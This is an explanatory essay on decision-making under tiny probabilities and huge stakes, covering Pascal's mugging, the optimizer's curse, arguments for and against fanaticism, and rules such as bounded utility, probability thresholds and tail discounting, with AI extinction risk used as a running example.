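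This check raises very low estimates and lowers very high ones, but hardly affects a figure such as 10%. It is also easy to misuse. Bostrom's mugger reminds Pascal that "we are all fallible" when he asks him how unlikely the magic powers are. But the formula also requires an estimate of how likely the disaster would be if the reassuring argument failed. In the mugger's case, this is the probability that he has magic powers if Pascal's argument against them fails. It is still minute, because refuting one reason to disbelieve the mugger doesn't supply a reason to believe him.

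### The optimizer's curse

The argument for Jackpot could also be wrong, but an ordinary discount for that possibility makes little difference if the payoff is large enough. If the government thinks the argument is 90% likely to be worthless, Go still gains 100 points. An enthusiast can also offset the discount by claiming a larger payoff. A better correction starts from how the estimate came to the government's attention.

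Suppose three options are equally good, and an analyst's estimate of each contains a random error that is as likely to be too high as too low. The analyst picks the option with the highest estimate, which is probably too high. On average, the result falls short of that estimate, even though none of the estimates was biased. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. In a 2007 correction to their original figures, they put the average shortfall at 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error when the three options are equal. The shortfall drops to 0.54 when the options' true values are one standard deviation apart, and to 0.07 when they are three apart.

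The optimizer's curse gets worse with more options. With 30 equally good options, the chosen one falls short of its estimated value by about twice the typical estimation error on average, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. Advisers can cause the same kind of overestimate when they search through many exotic scenarios and bring the government only the most impressive one.

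*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, stresses that the curse makes the estimate for the chosen option over-optimistic but does not necessarily make the choice a bad one. If all the estimates are equally reliable, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet. But if some estimates are much less reliable than others, those are more likely to rank highest by mistake.

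In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated this with 30 imaginary charities, half of them well studied and half speculative. The true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives in both groups. The errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50 lives for the well-studied charities and 200 for the speculative ones. A speculative charity had the highest estimated effect 93% of the time. A donor who chose the well-studied charity with the highest estimate saved nearly twice as many lives as a donor who chose the charity with the highest estimate overall.

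The remedy is to pull each estimate toward a *prior*, meaning what the analyst would have expected before seeing it:

adjusted estimate = k × estimate + (1 − k) × prior

k = 1 / [1 + (spread of errors / spread of true values)²]

In the simulation, k is 0.8 for the well-studied charities and 0.2 for the speculative ones. With a prior of zero, an estimate of 250 lives becomes 200 for a well-studied charity and 50 for a speculative one. After this correction, the donor chose the right type of charity about 75% of the time, up from about 30%.

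Holden Karnofsky applied the same formula to Pascal's mugging in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). GiveWell is a charity evaluator that he co-founded. Suppose the value of a person's possible actions has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Someone estimates that one action is worth X, but the estimate is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of X. The adjusted value is

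X / (X² + 1)

This is 0.5 when X is 1, about 0.1 when X is 10 and about 0.001 when X is 1,000. Beyond a certain point, a more extravagant claim carries less weight, so the mugger can't win by naming a bigger number.

For the running table, suppose the government expects from experience that unlisted effects are worth zero points on average, with a standard deviation of 30 points. If the error in Jackpot's 1,000 points has a standard deviation of 1,000, k is about 0.0009, so the gain shrinks to 0.9 points and Delay wins by a wide margin.

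But the result depends heavily on the prior. If the government thought unlisted effects had a standard deviation of 1,000 points, k would be one half and Go would keep 500. The effects of a transformative technology may, by definition, lie far outside past experience, so an enthusiast can argue that 30 is much too small. Karnofsky's formula also assumes a bell curve, which makes extreme values extraordinarily rare. If very large effects are more common than that, the estimate should shrink less. He acknowledged that people can rarely make such an adjustment formally, and he trusted his intuitions about these cases more than the formula.

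In practice, evaluators use rougher corrections. GiveWell does not explicitly adjust for the optimizer's curse, but titotal reports that GiveWell multiplies the estimated benefit of treating children for parasitic worms by 0.13 because the estimate is based mostly on follow-ups to one experiment. The government could also ask a second team to estimate Jackpot without seeing the first team's figures. If the 1,000 points were a chance overestimate, the second estimate will probably be much lower.

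### Risks of several per cent

The term "Pascal's mugging" requires very small probabilities as well as very high stakes, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging*. The entry therefore calls it a mistake to dismiss an argument about human extinction this way, as people sometimes do, when the probability isn't tiny. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) similarly argues that the objection isn't relevant to AI, where the claimed probabilities of disaster are "very far from tiny". Even the lowest of Paul Christiano's estimates, which covered a single year, was 4%.

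A 5% risk can change the choice in the running table without any enormous payoffs. Suppose extinction is worth 0 and the full benefits are worth 100. If Go has a 5% chance of causing human extinction and otherwise brings the full benefits, it is worth 95. A government that would accept at most a 1% chance of extinction for those benefits scores Ban at 99 and rejects Go. It would still reject Go if the true risk were 2%, so even a large error in the probability doesn't change the choice. By contrast, the case for Jackpot disappears if the probability is one in a hundred million instead of one in a million.

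Someone who agrees with Yann LeCun that there is nothing to worry about can reject the 5% estimate, but they would have to dispute the evidence and show why the estimate is wrong. They can't reject it just because it is small, since people buy insurance and wear seat belts against much smaller risks.

One person may have only a tiny effect on such a risk. Suppose a programme of 10,000 researchers would lower the risk of extinction from 5% to 4%. A government deciding whether to fund it is considering a change of one percentage point, which is too large to be a Pascalian gamble. A researcher deciding whether to join would lower the risk by one in a million on average, and will almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survives. But with eight billion people alive, that reduction still saves 8,000 lives in expectation, without counting future generations.

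The Forum's entry compares this kind of choice to voting. A single vote very rarely decides an election, but enough votes together always do, and the researchers' small contributions likewise add up to the programme's full effect. Payments to the mugger don't add up in this way, because a thousand more people handing over their wallets would not affect whether his magic is real.

The researcher still has to check whether the project could raise the risk, because some safety work also speeds up the development of dangerous systems. If a typical project has a 51% chance of lowering the risk by one in a million and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected benefit falls from 8,000 lives saved to 160. If the two chances are swapped, the project instead causes an expected loss of 160 lives. A researcher would need unusually good evidence to tell these two cases apart.

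## Whether tiny probabilities should carry unlimited weight

Suppose the government has checked the Jackpot scenario as carefully as it can and still believes Go has a one-in-a-million chance of a billion points. It has to decide whether such a small chance should determine its choice. If one in a million is enough, one in a trillion might be enough too, as long as the prize is a million times larger.

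*Fanaticism* is the view that some prize is always large enough. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, define it roughly as follows (they call it "recklessness"):

for any payoff x and any probability p above zero, there is a payoff y such that y with probability p, and nothing otherwise, is better than x for certain

Under the version for losses, people should accept any guaranteed loss to avoid a tiny chance of a bad enough one. Neither version specifies how large the prize or the loss must be.

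Maximizing expected value leads to fanaticism if value has no upper limit. A payoff of y with probability p has an expected value of p × y, which is more than a guaranteed payoff of x whenever y is above x/p. If Ban guarantees 40 points and p is one in a trillion, any payoff above 40 trillion points has a higher expected value than Ban. If payoffs can't go above some limit M, no payoff is large enough once p is below x/M. On the running table's original scale, which stops at 100, a payoff with a probability below 40% can never beat Ban. But a scale on which twice as many lives are always twice as good has no upper limit.

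### A millionth of a percentage point

Fanaticism became a practical question when philosophers applied expected value to human extinction. In 2013 Nick Bostrom estimated that Earth could support at least 10^16 future lives, for example if a billion people at a time lived on it for another billion years and each lived for a century. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or one in a hundred million, would then save

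10^16 × 10^−8 = 10^8 lives

in expectation. This is a hundred times a million lives. A donor who accepts the calculation should choose this tiny reduction over saving a million people for certain, even though the reduction will almost certainly make no difference.

Critics such as the philosopher David Thorstad object that humanity might survive this century and die out in a later one. Suppose ten billion people live in each century and every century carries a one-in-six chance of extinction. Humanity can then expect only about five centuries after this one, and the same reduction in risk saves about 500 lives instead of a hundred million.

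Tarsney (2026) points out in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* that a defender of expected value can answer that even a small chance of a long future is enough. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity soon becomes safe and has 10^16 more lives, the reduction is again worth about 100,000 lives. Nearly all of this value comes from a scenario that the donor thinks is 99.9% likely to be false.

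Someone can accept Bostrom's conclusion without being a fanatic, because one in a hundred million is not arbitrarily small. They might care about chances of that size and ignore anything below one in a trillion, though they would need a reason for putting the cutoff there.

### The devil's 50,000 trades

Beckstead and Thomas use a story to show that it is surprisingly hard to find a place to stop trading probability for larger payoffs. God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that is good for ten years but works with probability 0.999. The person accepts, and the devil offers another swap, which again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

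| Trades made | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 693 | 10^693 | Just under 50% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | Less than 1 in 10^21 |

After 50,000 trades, the person predictably dies that night. Each trade looked like an excellent deal, but together they exchanged a certain year of life for almost no chance of surviving the night.

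Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value gambles has one of three unattractive features. It may be fanatical. It may be *timid*, which means that however small a cut in probability counts as slight, there is some case where no increase in the payoff can make up for a slight cut. Or it may deny that "better than" is *transitive*, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The proof takes four steps:

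1. Start with any payoff x for certain.
2. If the theory is not timid, a large enough increase in the payoff can always make up for some slight cut in probability, say 0.1%. So there is a better prospect with a probability of 99.9%, a better one again with about 99.8%, and so on.
3. After n trades the probability is 0.999^n, which eventually falls below any probability above zero. It takes 27,618 trades to get below one in a trillion.
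4. If "better than" is transitive, the last prospect is better than the first. A tiny chance of an enormous payoff is therefore better than x for certain, which is fanaticism.

A well-known objection to denying transitivity is that it allows repeated losses. A person who prefers each new ticket to the one before, but prefers the first ticket to the last, would pay the devil a small fee to return to the first ticket, and could then repeat the whole sequence. Most of the debate is therefore between fanaticism and timidity.

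The blog post *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) argues instead that formal decision theory fails when values are huge, and that people can then set it aside without being irrational. This is a fair warning against trusting a formula in cases it handles badly. But the dying person still has to accept or refuse each trade, and stopping after 50 trades means refusing a fifty-first that looks just as good.

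### Why refusing a trade is costly

Defenders of fanaticism use trades like the devil's in a *spectrum argument*. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* (2022) starts with saving one stranger for certain. A 0.999999 probability of saving 10^10 strangers seems better, and so does each further step that slightly lowers the probability and vastly increases the number of lives saved. If each step is an improvement and "better than" is transitive, fanaticism follows.

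An opponent can deny that one of the steps is an improvement. Wilkinson admits that some people will think this a minor drawback, since denying a plausible claim about small trade-offs may seem less strange than accepting fanaticism. The spectrum argument shows that both sides have to reject something that looks obvious, but it doesn't show which side should change its view.

Beckstead and Thomas make refusal harder with a raffle that has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Suppose someone changes the prize so that it saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 otherwise. This seems clearly better, because a winning ticket will almost certainly save ten times as many people and at worst one fewer. The next change makes the prize 100,000 lives 99% of the time and 998 otherwise. After 1,000 such changes, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 lives and otherwise saves nobody.

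If every change is an improvement, the last raffle is better than the first. But a timid theory might imply that no number of lives saved with a probability of 9.9% is better than 1,000 lives saved with a probability of 10%. It would then also imply that one of the changes is not an improvement, and so that a 0.1% chance of saving one extra person matters at least as much as a 9.9% chance of saving ten times as many. This is a more serious problem for the theory than refusing one of the devil's trades, because each change risks so little.

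Wilkinson also argues that multiplying the number of lives at stake in both options by the same amount shouldn't change which option is better. Suppose an opponent of fanaticism says that a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving any number of lives is never better than saving 1,000 people for certain, but accepts that the same chance of saving 10^20 people is better than saving one person for certain. If we multiply both numbers of lives by 1,000, the choice is between a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10^23 people and saving 1,000 for certain, and the opponent now has to deny that the gamble is better.

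The opponent could avoid this by saying that a one-in-a-trillion chance never beats a certain benefit, even one minute of extra life. But then there must be two probabilities, as close together as we like, where a trivial benefit at the higher one is no worse than an astronomical benefit at the lower one. It seems better to admit that scale matters, because someone who mainly wants a good enough outcome has a reason to gamble with one life and not with a thousand.

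### Distant galaxies and the Indus Valley

Timid theories can also make a choice depend on things it doesn't affect. In an example from Beckstead and Thomas, a distant galaxy has a probability p of containing n happy lives. The first option creates n lives here with probability q, but only if the galaxy is empty. The second creates N lives here with probability p, but only if the galaxy is inhabited. If N is a trillion times n and p is a trillion times q, the second option is obviously better.

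The comparison changes if we count lives across the whole universe. The first option gives n lives with probability p + q, while the second gives n + N lives with probability p. On a timid theory, this slight loss of probability sometimes outweighs any gain in lives, so the theory does not recommend the second option. To avoid this result, a theory needs some form of *separability*, the principle that the choice between two options shouldn't depend on parts of the world that neither can change.

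Wilkinson uses uncertainty about the past to make a related argument. Suppose a donor can save one life for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving a vast number. The donor thinks the gamble is no better, however large the number. But the donor also cares about the total value of everything that ever happens, and doesn't know how good life was in the Indus Valley civilisation, which lasted from about 3300 to 1300 BCE.

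If this uncertainty is wide enough and has the right shape, the long shot stochastically dominates saving one life. For any total that the donor might hope the world reaches, saving one life makes the difference only if the world would otherwise fall short by one life or less, while winning the long shot makes the difference in almost every case where the world would otherwise fall short. If the uncertainty covers millions of lives, the long shot is more likely to make the difference, even at one-in-a-million odds.

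So a donor who accepts stochastic dominance must now choose the long shot. But if archaeologists later learned exactly how good life in the Indus Valley had been, the donor would again judge the long shot no better, whatever they learned. Wilkinson thinks it absurd to hold a view that one knows any possible discovery would overturn. The donor could reply that the right choice does depend on what happened in the Indus Valley, but would then need to study ancient history before choosing a charity.

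### The argument from Anteriority

The argument for fanaticism that Tarsney finds most compelling, though not ultimately convincing, starts from the idea that what matters is how things go for each individual. According to the principle of *Anteriority*, two prospects are equally good if they give every possible person the same chances of the same kinds of life. This implies that we should ignore how one person's luck is connected with another's.

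The table shows a simplified version with four equally likely scenarios. "Good" and "Bad" are outcomes. A, B, C and D are separate groups of happy people, each so large that Bad plus any one of them is better than Good.

| Prospect | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure thing | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Spread out | Bad + A | Bad + B | Bad + C | Bad + D |
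| Long shot | Bad + A, B, C and D | Bad | Bad | Bad |

"Spread out" is better than the sure thing because all its outcomes are better than Good. According to Anteriority, it is also exactly as good as the long shot, because everyone in the four groups has a 25% chance of a happy life under both prospects, and the people in Bad have the same lives under both. By transitivity, the long shot is better than the sure thing.

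If we use a million groups and a million scenarios instead of four, the long shot has a one-in-a-million chance of an enormous happy population and otherwise leads to Bad. It is still better than a guarantee of Good. The method works for any probability, so it leads to fanaticism even though we don't need to calculate an expected value.

Some people would reject the assumption that adding enough happy people can always turn a bad outcome into a better one. They may think that no amount of happiness makes up for certain kinds of suffering, or that we can't compare populations of different sizes. But many theories of population ethics accept the assumption, including some that give less and less weight to each extra person. Anyone who accepts it and wants to avoid fanaticism will probably have to give up Anteriority.

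Tarsney gives up Anteriority. To apply the principle, we have to identify the same person in different possible worlds, and he doubts that there are deep facts about this. He also describes a case, the Great Escape, in which Anteriority seems to give the wrong answer. A black hole will destroy all life on Earth in fifty years, and humanity can build one spacecraft to carry a few people to another star. The engine has two possible designs, and which one works depends on which of two equally likely theories of physics is true.

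| Design | Theory 1: the universe is huge and full of other civilisations | Theory 2: the universe is small and otherwise empty |
|---|---|---|
| Design 1 | Humanity survives, and so do the others | No intelligent life is left |
| Design 2 | Humanity dies out, but the others survive | Humanity survives |

Each person's chances are the same under both designs, so Anteriority implies that the designs are equally good. But Design 1 carries a 50% risk of leaving the universe with no intelligent life, while Design 2 makes it very likely that some will survive. Tarsney thinks people could reasonably prefer Design 2, even if it meant a small extra tax on everyone.

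A supporter of Anteriority can reply that an empty universe is bad for nobody, so there is no reason to sacrifice anything to avoid one. I find this hard to accept, and most people would probably choose Design 2. But the odds here are fifty-fifty, so the case supports fanaticism's opponents only indirectly. It suggests that people may reasonably care about the chance of a good enough outcome, which would give them a reason to refuse the long shot in the earlier table.

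### How much weight to give intuition

The simplest objection to fanaticism is that its conclusions are very hard to believe. Suppose humanity can either have hundreds of millions of years of peace and prosperity for certain, or take a gamble that has a one-in-10^100 chance of producing an even better future and otherwise causes immediate extinction. Tarsney notes that a fanatic must choose the gamble if the better future is good enough.

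Fanaticism also leads to Pascal's wager. If a tiny chance of an enormous finite payoff is better than a guaranteed smaller payoff, the same chance of an infinite payoff must be better too. Beckstead and Thomas therefore conclude that fanatics will prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite reward. Wilkinson gives the example of a donor who can either prevent one death from malaria or fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. A fanatic would fund the research because it has a tiny chance of eventually making infinitely many happy lives possible.

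Wilkinson replies that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when its false-positive rate was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These results are good reasons to distrust quick reactions, but weaker reasons to dismiss a judgement that many people still hold after thinking carefully about the numbers.

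The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that people live only once, and nobody lives long enough for a fanatical gamble to pay off. Wilkinson answers that many people make moral decisions, and if they all follow the same policy, even very improbable gambles will eventually pay off. But Earth has far too few people for this. If eight billion people each took a one-in-10^21 gamble every second for a century, the chance that any of them ever won would be only about 2.5%. The answer therefore works only if the universe contains vastly more decision-makers, which Wilkinson thinks is plausible.

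### A game that is better than any of its prizes

A more formal objection comes from the *St Petersburg game*. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands tails and pays the player $2 if this takes one flip, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. The expected payment is

1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which is infinite. A player who maximizes expected money should therefore pay any finite price to play, even though the game always pays a finite amount. The usual answer is that extra money matters less to people who are already rich. But this doesn't help if the prizes are in units of value and value has no upper limit.

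Beckstead and Thomas show that any fanatical theory has this problem, even one that doesn't use expected value. According to fanaticism, there is a payoff so large that a 1/2 chance of it is better than a certain payoff of 1. There is a second payoff so large that a 1/4 chance of it is better than the first for certain, a third so large that a 1/8 chance of it is better than the second for certain, and so on. For someone who goes by expected value, the first four payoffs could be 3, 13, 105 and 1,681.

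These payoffs can be used as the prizes in a coin-flipping game. The game includes a 1/4 chance of 13, which is better than 3 for certain, and a 1/8 chance of 105, which is better than 13 for certain. The chance of each later prize is likewise better than the previous prize for certain, so the game is better than any prize it can pay.

It seems obvious that if A is better than everything B could lead to, then A is better than B. But this principle implies that the game is better than itself. A fanatic has to reject either this principle or something equally basic, such as scenario-by-scenario dominance.

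### A money pump for fanatics

A *money pump* is a series of choices that leaves someone worse off than they needed to be, even though they follow their own preferences at every step. Tarsney builds one for fanatics out of three games. Blue and Blue Plus depend on the same coin, and Green depends on a different one. With the payoffs above, the prizes could be:

| Game | Tails on flip 1 (chance 1/2) | Flip 2 (1/4) | Flip 3 (1/8) | Flip 4 (1/16) |
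|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 3 | 13 | 105 | 1,681 |
| Blue | 13 | 105 | 1,681 | 53,793 |
| Blue Plus | 105 | 1,681 | 53,793 | 3,442,753 |

The player first chooses Blue or Blue Plus. Blue Plus pays more however the coin lands, but it also lets the player give up their prize after seeing it and play Green instead.

A fanatic prefers Green to every prize it offers, and so to every prize in the table. They know that if they won 105, 1,681 or any other amount from Blue Plus, they would swap it for Green, so choosing Blue Plus amounts to playing Green. Blue offers larger prizes than Green at the same odds, so they choose Blue. They know from the start that they will end up with less than if they had chosen Blue Plus and kept the prize.

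The fanatic could try to avoid the trap by planning to keep the prize and sticking to that plan. Tarsney doubts that a past plan gives someone a good reason to act against their current preferences. He thinks the fanatic's best reply is that, when infinitely many outcomes are possible, rational people may sometimes get a worse result than they could have had, because nobody can avoid every trap of this kind.

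A fanatic can also point out that nobody could offer these games. If the coin-flipping had to stop after 1,000 flips, the largest prize would be better than the game itself, so a player who won it would keep it, and the trap would no longer work every time. This makes the money pump less worrying in practice. But the argument is about whether fanatical preferences are consistent, and Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, notes that there may well be infinitely many possibilities for what our universe is like.

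### When the arguments for fanaticism contradict themselves

Russell finds that the principles behind two of the main arguments for fanaticism fail in infinite cases. One of them, used in the Indus Valley argument, is that we shouldn't judge A better than B if we know that we would judge it no better whatever we learned. Fanatics violate this principle when they judge Blue better than Green, because they know that they would prefer Green once they learned Blue's outcome. The principle therefore conflicts with fanaticism and can't support it.

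Separability, the principle behind the distant-galaxy argument, also fails. Suppose only the number of happy lives matters. Lottery W creates 2 lives if a coin first lands heads on flip 1, 4 if on flip 2, 8 if on flip 3, and so on. Lotteries X and Y also depend on one flip of a second coin.

| Lottery | Second coin heads: flip 1 | Flip 2 | Flip 3 | Second coin tails: flip 1 | Flip 2 | Flip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
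| W | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| X | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Y | 3 | 7 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X and Y together | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Two copies of W | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

X has a 1/2 chance of creating 1 life, a 1/4 chance of creating 3 and a 1/8 chance of creating 7. W has the same chances of creating 2, 4 and 8, so it is better than X, and it is better than Y for the same reason. If one lottery is in our galaxy and the other is in a distant galaxy, separability implies that two copies of W must be better than X and Y together. But the last two rows of the table are identical, so separability can't be true in every case.

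Anteriority has a similar problem. Tarsney describes two prospects with infinitely many possible outcomes. Each possible person has the same chances under both, so Anteriority implies that the prospects are equally good, even though every outcome of the first is better than every outcome of the second.

Fanatics can avoid these contradictions by limiting separability and Anteriority to gambles with finitely many outcomes, and the limited principles still lead to fanaticism. But Russell asks what reason there could be to accept separability in finite cases that wouldn't also support it in infinite ones. If we should ignore a distant galaxy because we can't affect it, it is hard to see why the number of possible outcomes there would matter.

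Russell proves that a version of the sure-thing principle, combined with a few other assumptions, leads to fanaticism about gains, losses or both. One of these assumptions is that a fixed, known fact about a distant place shouldn't change a choice that doesn't affect it. Another is that enough extra value in one part of the universe can always make up for a loss in another. Opponents of fanaticism therefore have to reject this version of the sure-thing principle or at least one of the other assumptions. Russell doesn't know whether fanaticism is true and finds every consistent view strange.

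The fanatic can still follow the limited principles in any choice with finitely many possible outcomes, while the opponent has to break some of them even in simple cases like the raffle. Fanaticism therefore looks stronger to someone who tests principles mainly on ordinary cases, and weaker to someone who thinks the contradictions in infinite cases show that the principles themselves are mistaken.

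## Rules that limit the weight of tiny probabilities

A government that refuses to let Jackpot determine its decision needs a rule that it can also apply to its other choices. It could limit how much an enormous payoff counts, or ignore outcomes that are very improbable or very far-fetched. These rules work in simple cases such as Jackpot, but several fail in the cases governments and donors face most often, where an action slightly changes a risk that is already large.

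### Putting a ceiling on utility

Decision theorists usually avoid fanaticism by separating how good an outcome is, its value, from how much it counts in a decision, its *utility*. A better outcome always has a higher utility, but utility never passes a fixed ceiling. For example, the government could convert each payoff v in its table with the formula

u(v) = 1,000 × v / (v + 100)

A payoff of 100 then has a utility of 500, and no payoff reaches 1,000.

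| Option | Easy | Workable | Hard | Jackpot | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 500 | 0 | 0 | Just under 1,000 | 167 |
| Delay | 459 | 444 | 167 | 286 | 357 |
| Ban | 286 | 286 | 286 | 286 | 286 |

Jackpot adds about 0.001 points to Go instead of 1,000, and raising the prize from a billion to a trillion would change almost nothing. The government still calculates an expectation in the ordinary way, so it avoids many of the money pumps that trap users of other rules.

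The main drawback of capping utility is extreme caution near the top of the scale. Suppose the cap is 1,000 and the world is already so good that its utility is 999. No gamble can add more than one point, while losing everything would subtract 999. The government would have to refuse a 99.8% chance of making the world a million times better if the other 0.2% meant losing everything. If utility also has a floor, people near the bottom would have to take extreme risks. They should accept a 99.8% chance of making a terrible world a million times worse for a 0.2% chance of escaping it.

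*In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett 2024) gives an even stranger case. Someone is almost certain that the world contains ten billion people, but thinks there is a one-in-10^18 chance that they are the only person who exists. They can either add 10^60 happy lives if the world is big, or add one happy life if it is small. If the value of ten billion lives is close enough to the upper bound, bounded utility favours the second option, even though it offers only a tiny chance of a tiny gain and the first offers a near-certain astronomical one.

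Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, shows that a ceiling on utility can also lead a theory to recommend a prospect that is worse for some people and better for no one, even if value is the sum of people's wellbeing.

It is also hard to say where the ceiling should be. Tarsney points out that the standard axioms of expected utility theory require only that people maximise the expectation of some increasing function of value. A government could set its ceiling so high that it never affected a real decision, or so low that saving a second million lives hardly counted.

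### Ignoring improbable scenarios

In a letter of 1714, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who also introduced the St Petersburg game, suggested treating small enough probabilities as zero. Barrett lists thresholds that later writers proposed: 1 in 10,000 (Buffon, 1777), 1 in 144,768 (Condorcet, 1785) and 1 in two quadrillion (Bradley Monton, 2019). Each possible prize in the St Petersburg game adds $1 to the game's expected value, which is infinite. If a player ignores every prize less likely than the threshold, the expected value falls to $13 with Buffon's threshold, $17 with Condorcet's and $50 with Monton's. The philosopher Nicholas Smith defends a weaker version, in which people may ignore tiny probabilities but don't have to.

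With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, the government would ignore Jackpot and choose Delay. But the result depends on how the analyst divides the scenarios. Suppose a technology has a 1-in-10,000 chance of destroying a city, and an engineer lists twenty equally likely ways it could happen. Each has a probability of 1 in 200,000, so the government would ignore all twenty. In a fair lottery with a million tickets, it would ignore every possible outcome.

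An obvious fix is to ignore an outcome only if it is much less probable than the most probable one. This handles the lottery, but it can still lead people to choose a dominated option. Suppose option A pays 10 points if a coin lands heads. If it lands tails, someone draws one of a million tickets, each of which pays a slightly different amount between 20 and 21 points. Option B pays 10 points for heads and 12 for tails. A is at least as good as B in every scenario and much better after tails. But each of A's possible payoffs after tails has a probability of one in two million. If the government ignores them all, it values A at 10 and B at 11, and chooses B. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) credits Kosonen and Yoaav Isaacs, among others, with showing how easily such rules conflict with dominance.

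Small risks also add up. Someone who ignores every risk of disaster below 1 in 10,000, and takes one just under that threshold each day for fifty years, has about an 84% chance of suffering a disaster. They could avoid this by applying the threshold to the fifty-year plan instead of to each day, but then the rule's result depends on how they group their choices.

### Trimming the extremes

*Tail discounting* avoids the splitting problem by ranking the payoffs instead of considering each scenario separately. The government chooses a threshold, such as 0.01%. It ignores a payoff if the chance of doing at least that well, or at least that badly, is below the threshold. It then averages the rest.

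This removes Jackpot, because Go has only a one-in-a-million chance of yielding a billion or more. It keeps nearly all of A's payoffs after tails, because A has almost a 50% chance of yielding at least 20. A is then worth about 15 points and B 11, so the government chooses A. If two options tie after trimming, the government can compare their full expected values, which ensures that it never chooses a dominated option.

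However, a money pump can exploit people who trim the extremes. Barrett describes two boxes that have a 10% chance of both being winners and are otherwise both losers.

| Box | Winners (10%) | Losers (90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | $1,000,000 or nothing, with equal chances | $20 |
| Safe | $1,000 | $10 |

Suppose the threshold is just above 5%. Risky has a 5% chance of paying a million dollars and a 5% chance of paying nothing, so the player ignores both and values it at $20. Safe is worth $109. The player therefore pays a dollar for Safe rather than taking Risky for free.

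The host then announces whether the boxes are winners or losers. If they are winners, Risky now has a 50% chance of paying a million, which is too high to ignore. If they are losers, Risky pays $20 and Safe pays $10. Either way, the player pays another dollar to swap to Risky, which they could have had for nothing.

Foresight doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the player can either buy Safe now or wait for the announcement and then take either box for free. They know they would choose Risky after the announcement, but Risky looks worse to them now. So they pay for Safe immediately, even though they could wait and take it for free.

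Players could avoid this problem by making a plan and sticking to it, but the fanatic can give the same reply to the money pump built from St Petersburg games. Barrett argues that the fanatic's problem is worse, because a fanatic would pay any finite sum to swap back. Both cases count against their respective rules, though the trimmer's is easier to set up because it needs only two boxes rather than infinitely many possible prizes.

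### Ignoring far-fetched possibilities

People may object to Pascal's mugger because his story is absurd, rather than because it is improbable. Kaczmarek tests this in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger* with two requests for pocket change. A shifty stranger promises to use magic to save a quadrillion people in another dimension. A warlord promises to release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Even if both offers have the same expected value, many people would refuse the stranger and pay the warlord. A probability threshold can't explain the different responses if the chances are equally small.

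Kaczmarek explains that snow in Los Angeles would be a surprise, while working magic would force us to scrap our understanding of how the world works. He first considers letting people ignore any outcome that would require a large enough change to their picture of the world. This rule fails when they are torn between two pictures. Suppose two theories of physics are equally likely, and a device built in a garage would destroy the world according to one and do nothing according to the other. Destruction is outlandish on the second theory, but switching the device on would still be wrong.

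His revised rule therefore lets people ignore an outcome only if they give a tiny combined probability to all the theories in which it occurs. They can't ignore the device, because they give the dangerous theory a 50% chance, but they can ignore the magician however many people he promises to save.

This brings back a probability threshold but applies it to theories instead of events. That is an improvement because splitting an event into twenty versions doesn't make the theory behind it less likely. It still doesn't settle whether the government may ignore Jackpot. Michael I. Jordan, who calls superintelligence a science-fiction term, might group Jackpot with the magician, while an enthusiast would say that Jackpot needs no new laws of nature. Their disagreement would be about how the technology works, which evidence can help resolve.

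### Barrett's defence of moderation

Barrett calls any view that rejects fanaticism "moderate" and argues that the case against moderation is weaker than it looks. He tries to show that each argument for fanaticism either affects only some moderate views or raises equally serious problems for fanatics.

The devil's trades seem to force moderates to name a precise point at which a slightly smaller probability becomes unacceptable. Barrett replies that the boundary between negligible and non-negligible probabilities is vague, like the boundary of a heap of sand. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet nobody concludes that a single grain is a heap. In the same way, each trade can look acceptable even though the last ticket is clearly worthless.

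This explains why people can't say where they would stop and why Condorcet's exact figure of 1 in 144,768 seems odd. But it gives little guidance near the boundary. Buffon's and Monton's thresholds differ by a factor of 200 billion. Jackpot's probability of one in a million lies between them, so a government would ignore it under Buffon's threshold and let it decide the choice under Monton's.

### Small probabilities and small differences

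So far the long shots have had a tiny chance of success, and the safe options have had none. Tarsney argues that real choices usually look different, and uses a pair of tables to show how. Here are both with numbers filled in, starting with a small probability:

| Option | Scenario 1 (99.9998%) | Scenario 2 (0.0002%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure gain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long shot | 0 | 1,000,000 | 2 |

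In the other table, only the difference in probability is small:

| Option | Scenario 1 (49.9999%) | Scenario 2 (50.0001%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure gain | 1,000,001 | 1 | 500,000 |
| Long shot | 0 | 1,000,000 | 500,001 |

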